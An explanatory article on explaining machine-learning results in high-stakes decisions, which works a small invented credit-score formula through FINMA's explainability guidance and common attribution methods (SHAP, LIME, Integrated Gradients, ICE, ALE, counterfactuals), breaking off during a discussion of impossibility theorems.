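# Explaining machine-learning results in high-stakes decisions: what drives them and how they behave when conditions change

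## What it means to explain a model's result

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, which scan a doctor looks at first or which benefit claim an official investigates. A model is a function learned from data that turns the recorded facts of a case, called features (such as an applicant's income or a patient's blood pressure), into a score, a class or a text. The function may contain millions of learned numbers, too many for anyone to follow by reading, so the people responsible for a decision need some other explanation of how the model produced its output. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, already had a sizeable explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2026).

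In *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (No. 08/2024), the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) says that explainability includes understanding "the drivers of the applications or the behaviour under different conditions", so that people can assess "the plausibility and robustness of the results". FINMA had observed that people often could not understand, explain or reproduce results, and so could not assess them critically.

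The guidance describes what FINMA looked at under existing financial law when a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It was not a new rule, and Switzerland has no AI statute. In its annual report for 2025, though, FINMA says the guidance contains its expectations. FINMA (2025) surveyed around 400 Swiss institutions between November 2024 and January 2025. About half had AI applications in use or under development, and the institutions counted insufficient explainability among the greatest risks. Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that FINMA's latest Risk Monitor has since added a warning about autonomous AI agents.

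FINMA's sentence contains two questions: what drives the output, and how does it behave when conditions change? The answers should make it possible to test whether the result is plausible and whether it is robust. FINMA defines none of these four terms. Explainability itself has no agreed definition that FINMA could have borrowed, as *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) points out: US agencies define it by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD starts from what the people affected can understand.

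### The example score

A small invented credit model makes the definitions easier to check:

score = 0.5 × min(income, 60) − 10 × late payments − 5 × late payments × other open loan

Income is in thousands, "other open loan" is 1 or 0, and the lender approves at 18 or more. The example includes an applicant whom the lender refuses and a baseline, which is a reference case used to explain a prediction by comparison.

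| | Income | Late payments | Other open loan | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | 80 | 1 | 1 | 15 | refusal |
| Baseline case | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | approval |

Unlike real credit models, this one fits on one line, so anyone can check an explanation of it against the formula.

### Drivers

A driver is a feature that the model's output depends on. Late payments drive the example score, but the applicant's postcode does not, because the formula does not include it.

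However, a model's output can depend on a feature in one region of its inputs and not in another. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. A feature is globally irrelevant to a prediction function f if no change to it ever alters the output. Their measure of global relevance is the largest gap |f(x) − f(x′)| between two cases that agree on every other feature. For income in the example score, that gap is 30 points, the difference in score between an income of zero and an income of 60 or more. A feature is locally irrelevant at a given case if changing it does not alter the output anywhere in some neighbourhood of that case. Income is locally irrelevant for the refused applicant, whose score stays at 15 after a raise or pay cut of five thousand. One analyst can therefore correctly report that income matters a great deal to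 this model, while another correctly reports that small changes in this applicant's income make no difference.

Raskutti and colleagues also describe kinds of relevance that need data as well as a function:

- A feature can be statistically associated with the outcome, either by itself or after allowing for all the other features.
- It can have predictive value, in the sense that the best achievable error rises when the modeller leaves it out.
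- It can have a causal effect, in the sense that an intervention on it changes the distribution of the outcome.

Suppose a lender records both monthly and annual income, and the two figures always agree. Each predicts repayment on its own but adds nothing to the other, so dropping one doesn't reduce accuracy. A model trained on both may still use only the annual figure, and then monthly income doesn't drive its results. Methods that rank features by "importance" differ in whether they measure how well a feature predicts on its own, what it adds to the other features, or how much the model uses it. Raskutti and colleagues warn against swapping these methods or benchmarking them against each other unless they measure the same thing.

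The ambiguity matters in arguments about discrimination. A lender can truthfully say that its model has no input for gender, yet the scores can still differ between men and women because their incomes differ. The lender's statement is only about the function. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, and whether they are depends on the population as well as the function.

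### Drivers, causes and correct decisions

A driver, by this definition, need not be a cause of anything outside the model. Martens and colleagues contrast two questions that a refused applicant might ask: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The formula, the applicant's data and the threshold of 18 explain why the system refused, but not why this person might fail to repay. A late payment may follow from a lost job, an illness or a forgotten transfer, and it may predict default largely because it is a proxy for such things. A model can predict well from proxies, often without needing the causes themselves. Martens and colleagues add that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble separating explanations of a model's decision from explanations of the real-world outcome.

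The difference matters when someone acts on an explanation. If the applicant pays off the other loan, the score will rise, but determining whether the applicant also becomes more likely to repay the new one takes an experiment or causal assumptions. *FADO* (2026) presents a model built for this sort of question. The model was trained on a large class of synthetic data-generating processes. It takes a table of data and estimates the effect of intervening on each feature, for all features at once. The resulting rankings differ qualitatively from those of existing predictive attribution methods, as one would expect if the two kinds of ranking measure different things. The accuracy of the causal ranking presumably depends on how well the synthetic processes match the real one.

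Whether the lender should have refused is a separate question. The answer depends on the law, the approval threshold, and whether the applicant would have repaid, which the lender will never observe because it refused the loan. The threshold is not part of the model, so a lender willing to take more risk could use the same scores and approve at 15.

An explanation can be correct even when the decision it explains is wrong, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that explanation methods should work on incorrect predictions just as they do on correct ones. It is also a mistake to infer what a model predicted from a list of the features that drove the prediction. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who rejects a plea agreement because the most important features in a prediction of reoffending were unstable employment, lack of community support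 and a criminal record, even though the model had predicted a low risk.

### Behaviour under different conditions

A list of drivers leaves most of a model's behaviour unexplained. Feature importance indicates which variables contribute most to the predictions, but, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out, it does not give the direction of the association, the values at which a variable starts to matter, or the interactions between variables. The example score has all of these complications. Someone who knew only that income, late payments and other loans matter could not predict that a raise would not improve the score of an applicant earning 80 thousand, or that another open loan takes ten points from a person with two late payments but none from a person with a clean record.

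Those are changes to the inputs, and a reader can calculate their effects from the formula. The effects of changes in population, place or time are harder to predict. If the lender expands into another country, the same inputs will give the same score, but that score may no longer correspond to the same risk. A reader can know every term of the formula without knowing whether 18 will separate good payers from bad ones next year. Evidence for that comes from running the model on other data and following what happens to people.

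FINMA's list of tests covers both sorts of change. It includes sensitivity analyses and stress tests, in which the tester constructs borderline cases and watches the output, and backtesting and out-of-sample tests, in which the tester already knows the correct answer. FINMA also looked at whether firms monitor their input data for drift. A firm can do nearly all of this without knowing the drivers. The "or" in FINMA's sentence therefore has a practical meaning, since a firm whose model is too complex to read can still learn a good deal about its behaviour. FINMA does not specify how much testing would make up for not knowing the drivers.

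### Plausibility and faithfulness

A result passes the test of plausibility when what drives the model agrees with what people know about the subject. A credit score that falls with late payments passes easily. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a pneumonia model that fails, because it owed its performance to confounding details of the X-ray images, such as hooks at the edges. Such a feature is called a shortcut, which predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Any radiologist would reject a hook as a sign of pneumonia, but only if they knew that the model used it.

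The explanation a radiologist sees may be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Checking that explanation against a loan officer's experience would test only the explanation, not the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" differently, to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and the two senses should be kept separate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who believes that it reflects the model's reasoning.

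An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately describes how the model works.

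Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and each relies on an assumption. If the explanation is itself a small model, they check how often it makes the same decisions as the original. They check whether similar cases with similar outputs get similar explanations. Or they erase the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this erasure test to the assumption that features contribute independently of one another. That assumption is false even for the example score, where the other loan counts only in combination with late payments.

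*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it somewhere, which makes it more sensible to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of cases. This seems right, but it requires whoever offers the explanation to say how faithful it is and where.

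### Robustness

Robustness is the degree to which a result holds when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A credit score that changes when someone misses a payment can still be robust, because a missed payment should affect the score.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that "the model is robust" is incomplete unless it specifies a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far the modifier may change) and a tolerance (how much the target may move). A target is robust to a modifier if no value of the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In the baseline case, the target could be the approval and the modifier errors in the reported income, with no change of decision tolerated. If the true income is 36 thousand instead of the reported 40 thousand, the score is 18 and the approval stands. At 35 thousand, the score is 17.5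 and the lender refuses. The approval is therefore robust to an overstatement of four thousand but not to one of five thousand.

In practice, the target that matters most is usually the model's performance after deployment. Freiesleben and Grote describe a loan model that treated demographic groups fairly at first but after some months gave marginalised groups higher interest rates, because more privileged applicants had learned to game it. This can happen even if the model's function stays the same. They also distinguish testing robustness from improving it. Developers can test a COVID-19 model by running it on images from several makes of X-ray machine. If it fails, they have to train a new model to improve robustness, perhaps on images with altered backgrounds.

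Explanations can lack robustness too. In an example from Martens and colleagues, one approximate method, run twice on the same model and data with different random seeds, may pick out two different sets of important features. Repeating the run would expose that problem, but agreement between runs doesn't establish that the explanation is right, since a stable ranking can, as Raskutti and colleagues note, consistently measure the wrong kind of relevance.

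### Kinds of explanation and their readers

A global explanation describes a model's overall behaviour, while a local one explains a single output. "Late payments always lower the score" is a global explanation, and an explanation of why this applicant scored 15 is local. Neither can replace the other. For example, income affects scores across the model's range but has no effect in cases close to this applicant's.

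The example score is also an inherently interpretable model, meaning that its own form explains it, as with a short decision tree. For models that nobody can read, a separate procedure produces a post-hoc explanation after training. One type is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in one prediction. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for this. Another type is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby case that would have received a different decision. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic to explain an opaque algorithm with a second complex one. A post-hoc method can also produce several technically correct explanations of the same output, so a bank could show the one about income and job tenure and withhold the one about gender.

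An inherently interpretable model needs no second algorithm to explain it, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for such models on the grounds that their explanations are faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Attention mechanisms are the parts of a language model that weight some words above others. Researchers considered them inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on how faithfully those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

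What counts as enough explanation depends on who is asking. A developer looks for faults, such as a shortcut or a badly recorded feature, and needs detail about the whole model. A validator, who checks the model independently of its developers, needs documentation, assumptions and test results good enough to challenge the design; FINMA found that only a few firms had qualified staff independently review the entire development process. A clinician has one patient and little time, and needs to know whether the drivers make medical sense for this patient and whether the model has worked well on similar patients and equipment. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice because its explanation matches the doctor's own view, so such a match is weak evidence that the advice is sound. A refused applicant needs to know which recorded facts affected the decision, in order to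 correct a wrong one or contest the decision. The applicant also needs to know what change would lead to a different answer.

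## How the common explanation methods work

Some explanation methods show which facts lowered the refused applicant's score, and others show what change would lead to approval. In the example, late payments lowered the score the most, but closing the other loan would be enough for approval, even though that loan had lowered the score the least.

Most of the common methods work by changing some of a trained model's inputs and recording how the output changes. They differ in what values they substitute for the originals and in how they average the results, and those choices determine what the resulting numbers mean.

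### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. When analysts use it to explain a prediction, the features take the place of the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the prediction and the output for a baseline. In the example, the difference is −5, because the applicant scores 15 and the baseline case scores 20.

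The calculation starts with the baseline case and switches its features, one at a time, to the applicant's values. Each switch changes the score, and that change counts towards the feature that was switched. The size of the change can depend on which features were switched earlier, so the calculation averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Raising income from 40 to 80 thousand adds 10 points in any order, but the other two features interact, so their changes depend on the order.

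| Which switches first | Change from late payments | Change from other loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | −10 | −5 |
| Other loan | −15 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −12.5 | −2.5 |

The Shapley values are therefore +10 for income, −12.5 for late payments and −2.5 for the other loan, which sum to −5.

In general, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

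φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before i. For late payments, the second bracket is −15 if S contains the other loan and −10 if it does not. Each happens in half of all orders, which gives −12.5 again.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularised the idea under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction. A feature that is missing from the case must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features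 are, its number must not fall. But the proof takes v as given. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the choice of v is often the most consequential one in the whole method, because v defines what it means for a feature to be absent.

The baseline is part of that choice. Suppose the baseline case also had another open loan. It would still score 20, since it has no late payments, and the difference to explain would still be −5. But late payments would now get −15 and the other loan 0, because both cases have one. If the baseline case earned 60 thousand instead of 40, income would get 0. The statement "Late payments lowered your score by 12.5 points" is therefore incomplete unless the lender adds "compared with someone who earns 40 thousand and has no late payments and no other loan".

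An exact calculation requires v for all 2ᵈ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features. SHAP software therefore samples feature orders at random or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. A version called TreeSHAP quickly finds exact values for models that combine many decision trees.

### Breaking or keeping correlations among features

Lenders often want to compare an applicant with their customers in general instead of with one invented person. They can do this in two ways, which can give different answers about whether a feature matters at all.

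An interventional Shapley value fills in the absent features with values from reference cases, regardless of the known features. This breaks any correlation between the absent and known features. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the result equals the average of the Shapley values obtained with each reference case in turn as the baseline. A conditional Shapley value keeps the correlations by defining v(S) as the average output among cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S.

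Suppose half of the lender's customers live in the north and earn 80 thousand, the other half live in the south and earn 40 thousand, and nobody has late payments or another loan. The lender's records contain both income and region. The average score is 25 and a northern customer scores 30, so the explanation has to account for the 5-point difference.

| | Expected score if only income is known | Expected score if only region is known | Value for income | Value for region |
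| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | 30 | 25 | +5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 30 | 30 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Region isn't in the formula, so it is not a driver and its interventional value is zero. Its conditional value is as large as income's, because anyone who knows the region can work out the income. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect in a linear model, where a feature with a coefficient of zero has as large a conditional value as a correlated feature that the model uses.

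The interventional method has a different weakness, which is that it requires scores for northerners who earn 40 thousand, and there are none. The example formula still gives a sensible score for such a person, but a complex model trained without such cases could produce almost anything. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional values rely on cases that do not occur.

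Keeping the correlations also requires estimating the conditional distribution, which is typically unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found conditional values to be highly sensitive to sparse data. The better choice seems to depend on the purpose. A validator who wants to find out what the model uses needs interventional values. An auditor who suspects that scores carry information about gender may learn more from conditional values, because gender can have a large conditional value even when it isn't an input to the model.

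SHAP values can be conditional or interventional. Lundberg and Lee defined them with conditional expectations, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which produces interventional values. TreeSHAP offers both. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a third option, in which the absent values come from a causal model of the features.

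### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the baseline with a neighbourhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to answer the question of which simple formula best imitates the model near one case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text, the copies lack random words; for an image, they have greyed-out patches; for a table, they have different numbers.
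2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear formula with only a few features to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME assumes that the model is close to linear within the neighbourhood, whose size the user sets through the width σ. To see how much this matters, we can compare five copies of the applicant that differ only in income. At incomes of 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 thousand, their scores are 5, 15, 15, 15 and 15.

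| Width σ (thousands) | Weight of the copies at 60 and 100 | Weight of the copies at 40 and 120 | LIME's coefficient for income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

The explanation shows no effect of income when the neighbourhood is narrow and a positive effect when it is wide. A coefficient of 0.08 would imply that a raise of 10 thousand adds 0.8 points to the applicant's score, but it adds nothing. The curve's slope is 0.5 below an income of 60 thousand and zero above it, so 0.08 is not the slope at any income.

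The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Annexe 3* of its guidance that nobody has settled how to define the neighbourhood, and that small changes in its scale can lead to very different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result. However, a good fit applies only to the kinds of alteration made in those copies. For example, greying out patches of a photograph will not reveal that a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

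A rough explanation can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right for 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a shortcut that was not apparent from its accuracy.

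Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any model, fits a weighted linear formula to altered copies of the input, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the coefficients equal to Shapley values. LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb, so its coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

### Gradients, saliency maps and Integrated Gradients

For a neural network, software can quickly compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly from its value in this exact case. At the applicant's values, the gradient is 0 for income, −15 for late payments and −5 for the other loan, if we treat the last two as continuous quantities.

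Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made saliency maps by computing the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. Each pixel's brightness shows the largest gradient among its colour channels, ignoring sign. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. The method relies on the network behaving almost linearly around the image. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with an error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, not object locations.

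The trouble with gradients is that they vanish wherever the model is flat. Income gets 0 in the example, although the applicant's higher income is worth 10 points compared with the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered this a basic defect. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x:

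IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line and multiplies the average by the change in the feature. Income reaches 60 thousand halfway from the baseline case to the applicant. The gradient for income is 0.5 before that point and 0 after it, so the average is 0.25, and multiplying by the change of 40 gives +10. The gradient for late payments moves steadily from −10 to −15, which gives −12.5. The gradient for the other loan moves from 0 to −5, which gives −2.5.

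These are exactly the Shapley values, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because it is always the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values divide the credit equally because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", but argue that theirs is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. Others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) offers new sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

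Integrated Gradients needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out ordinary decision trees. It also assumes that the model's outputs are meaningful all along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant. Points on that line can be impossible, such as a person with half a late payment and half an open loan. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested this weakness by adding a bump to a function far from the point they were explaining. The attribution changed substantially whenever the line passed through the bump.

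For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects. They used it with a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and the attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, which a specialist can check against the photograph. But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any black pixel, so the method attributes nothing to a black spot even if the network relies heavily on it.

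### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ranks features by how much the model's accuracy depends on each of them across a whole data set, whereas the methods so far explain one output at a time. A feature's importance is the increase in the model's error when the analyst shuffles that feature's values among cases with known outcomes.

Suppose the test data contain two customers with no late payments and no other loans. They earn 40 and 80 thousand, and their scores of 20 and 30 are exactly right. Swapping their incomes makes each score wrong by 10 points, so income has an importance of 10. Swapping their late payments changes nothing, so late payments have an importance of zero, even though they have the largest attribution in the refused applicant's case. If both customers earned more than 60 thousand, income would also have an importance of zero.

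A model's scores can also depend on a feature that doesn't help predict repayment. Shuffling that feature may leave the error unchanged, so low importance doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

Shuffling a feature breaks its correlations with other features, as interventional Shapley values do. If a model uses both monthly and annual income, shuffling one creates people whose two incomes contradict each other. Analysts can instead use measures that keep the correlations. When features are highly correlated, the two approaches often give drastically different results, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) attributes serious shortcomings to both.

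### ICE curves and partial dependence

An attribution of +10 for income compares the applicant, who earns 80 thousand, with somebody who earns 40 thousand. It does not show whether a raise would increase the applicant's score. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve can show this. The analyst takes one case, holds every other feature fixed, moves one feature through its range and plots the output. The applicant's curve for income rises from −15 at an income of zero to 15 at 60 thousand and is flat from there on, so a raise would not help.

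A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves of all cases in the data. For a feature with value s, it is

PD(s) = (1/N) Σ f(s, other features of case i)

and it describes how the model's average output changes as the feature changes. With just the applicant and the baseline case as data, the calculation for the other loan is short.

| Other open loan | Applicant's score | Baseline case's score | Partial dependence |
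| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Yes | 15 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Difference | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The average drop is 2.5 points, although neither person's own drop is 2.5. It matches the other loan's Shapley value only by coincidence, because the average drop is taken over two people, while the Shapley value is an average over the orders in which one applicant's features can switch. Adding a third person with a clean record would reduce the average drop to 1.7 points but wouldn't change that applicant's Shapley value, measured against the same baseline case.

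Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* to show what this averaging hides. In one of their simulations, a feature raised the outcome for half the cases and lowered it for the other half. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect, while the ICE curves formed two groups with opposite slopes. Similarly, in their model of Boston house prices, the age of the homes in a district barely affected the predicted price on average, but the prediction rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few.

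ICE curves that all have the same shape indicate that the feature does not interact with the others. For example, the applicant's and the baseline case's income curves are parallel, 15 points apart. Their late-payment curves have different slopes, because each late payment takes 15 points off the applicant's score and 10 off the baseline case's.

These curves are useful for judging plausibility. The ICO recommends partial dependence for checking that an output moves in only one direction as a feature rises, for example that a score never improves with more late payments. The average curve can pass that check while some individual curves fail it, so a validator should look at both. Both kinds of curve rely on realistic combinations of features, but moving one feature through its whole range while the others stay fixed can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years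 of work experience.

### Accumulated local effects

One way to avoid impossible people is to compare only real groups, for example the average score of customers who earn 60 thousand with that of customers who earn 40 thousand. But this mixes the effect of income with the effects of everything that varies with it. Suppose every customer who earns 40 thousand or less has one late payment, those who earn more have none, and nobody has another loan. The lower earners average 30 points and the higher earners 10. Only half of that 20-point difference comes from income.

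Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals. For each case inside an interval, the model runs twice, once with the feature at the upper edge and once at the lower edge, and everything else as it was. The analyst averages these differences within the interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

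ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, other features of case i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other features of case i) ]

Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the edges of interval k, which contains nₖ cases. The outer sum stops at the interval that contains x. A final step shifts the curve so its average is zero.

In the example, the customers who earn between 40 and 60 thousand have clean records. Raising their income from 40 to 60 thousand raises their scores from 20 to 30, so the local effect is 10. The late payments of poorer customers do not affect this result. The local effect is also 10 between 20 and 40 thousand, and it is 0 between 60 and 80 thousand. ALE therefore recovers the true shape of the income curve without giving a rich customer a poor customer's income. In Apley's simulations with strongly correlated features, ALE came much closer to the true curves than partial dependence did.

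The method also takes less computation. It needs two model runs per case however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence needs one run per case for every point on the curve, which is 25 times as many for a curve with 50 points. The method assumes that the model behaves sensibly within each interval and that the analyst has chosen reasonable intervals. According to the ICO, too many intervals make the estimates unstable, and too few hide the complexity of the model. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a recent application to survival predictions, uses 20 intervals, with edges at quantiles of the data.

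ALE is still an average, and Apley warns against interpreting a single feature's curve on its own when that feature interacts strongly with others. For the product x₁ × x₂ with correlated features, partial dependence gives a flat line and ALE gives a parabola. Apley sees no clear reason to call either more meaningful. Both methods have two-feature versions that show the interaction.

### Counterfactual explanations

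A counterfactual explanation works backwards from the decision that the applicant wants. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find the nearby case x′ for a person x and a desired output y′, they minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

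The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the person's real data. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to the target.

For the applicant, an approval needs a score of at least 18.

| Change to the applicant | New score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any higher income | 15 | refusal |
| No other open loan | 20 | approval |
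| No late payment | 30 | approval |
| No other open loan, but a second late payment | 10 | refusal |

So changing the feature with the smallest attribution is enough to reverse the decision, while changing the feature with the positive attribution cannot help. Removing the late payment would also reverse the decision. This is useless to someone who really paid late, but important to an applicant who wants to contest the decision because their record is wrong. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

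Wachter and colleagues' definition requires all other variables to remain constant. In the last row they don't: repaying the other loan leaves the applicant short of money, a second payment is late, and the score falls to 10, lower than before. They deliberately avoid a causal model, which they consider very hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. The counterfactual correctly describes the function, but a person may not be able to change one fact without changing others.

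The distance d determines which case counts as nearest. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (the median absolute deviation) and adding up the results, which tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features. A lender would need to adjust this formula if more than half of its customers have no late payments, because the median absolute deviation of the number of late payments would be zero and the formula would divide by it.

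They showed the effect of the distance using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. With their preferred distance, it changed only exam scores and, for the black students, race, which showed that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. Race could still have affected the predictions for the other students, even though their counterfactuals did not change it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the features a decision depends on.

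### What each method leaves out

More computing power can reduce the gaps that come from poor approximation. The gaps below would remain even if every calculation were exact, because they result from what each method is designed to produce.

| Method | What it leaves out | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | the effect of changing the case further, and which features act together | +10 for income, though a raise has no effect |
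| LIME | bends in the model within the neighbourhood, and everything outside it | one coefficient for a curve that rises and then flattens |
| Gradients and saliency maps | the effect of any larger change; saliency maps also omit its direction | 0 for income, though a fall to 40 thousand would cost 10 points |
| Integrated Gradients | the model's behaviour away from the line between baseline and case | nothing about an applicant with a late payment and no other loan |
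| Permutation importance | individual cases and the direction of an effect | 0 for late payments if nobody in the data has any |
| Partial dependence and ALE | differences between cases | an average drop of 2.5 that applies to neither person |
| ICE curves | changes to several features at once | nothing about closing the loan and then paying late |
| Counterfactuals | the contributions of the other features, and whether the change is feasible | approval after closing the loan, but no mention of income |

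Apart from permutation importance, none of these methods uses the true outcomes. If late payments stopped predicting default next year, the applicant's Shapley values, ICE curves and counterfactuals would stay the same.

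## What mathematical proofs show about explanations

The refused applicant's income has an attribution of +10, yet the formula shows that a raise would not improve the score. If nobody could read the model, the applicant would have only the +10 and might well conclude that earning more would help. Researchers have proved when a reader can draw such conclusions from an explanation. The problems below arise even when the software computes the explanation exactly and the lender is honest.

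### One attribution, three models

Imagine three lenders. Lender A uses the example score, while lenders B and C use the same formula with a different income term.

| Lender | Income term | Attribution for income | Applicant's score now | Score after a raise to 100 thousand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 × min(income, 60) | +10 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 10 + 0.25 × income | +10 | 15 | 20 |
| C | income − 20 up to 60 thousand, then 70 − 0.5 × income | +10 | 15 | 5 |

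At all three lenders, income adds 20 points to the baseline case's score and 30 to the applicant's. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients therefore both give income +10, and the other two features stay at −12.5 and −2.5. The applicant gets the same refusal, score and attributions from each lender. But raising their income to 100 thousand would change nothing at lender A, get them the loan at lender B and lower their score at lender C.

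Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen with any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output for the baseline. Linearity matters for models that add up separate terms for separate features: the number for each feature then depends only on that feature's own term. If gⱼ is the term for feature j, the two properties together fix the attribution at

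φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the baseline

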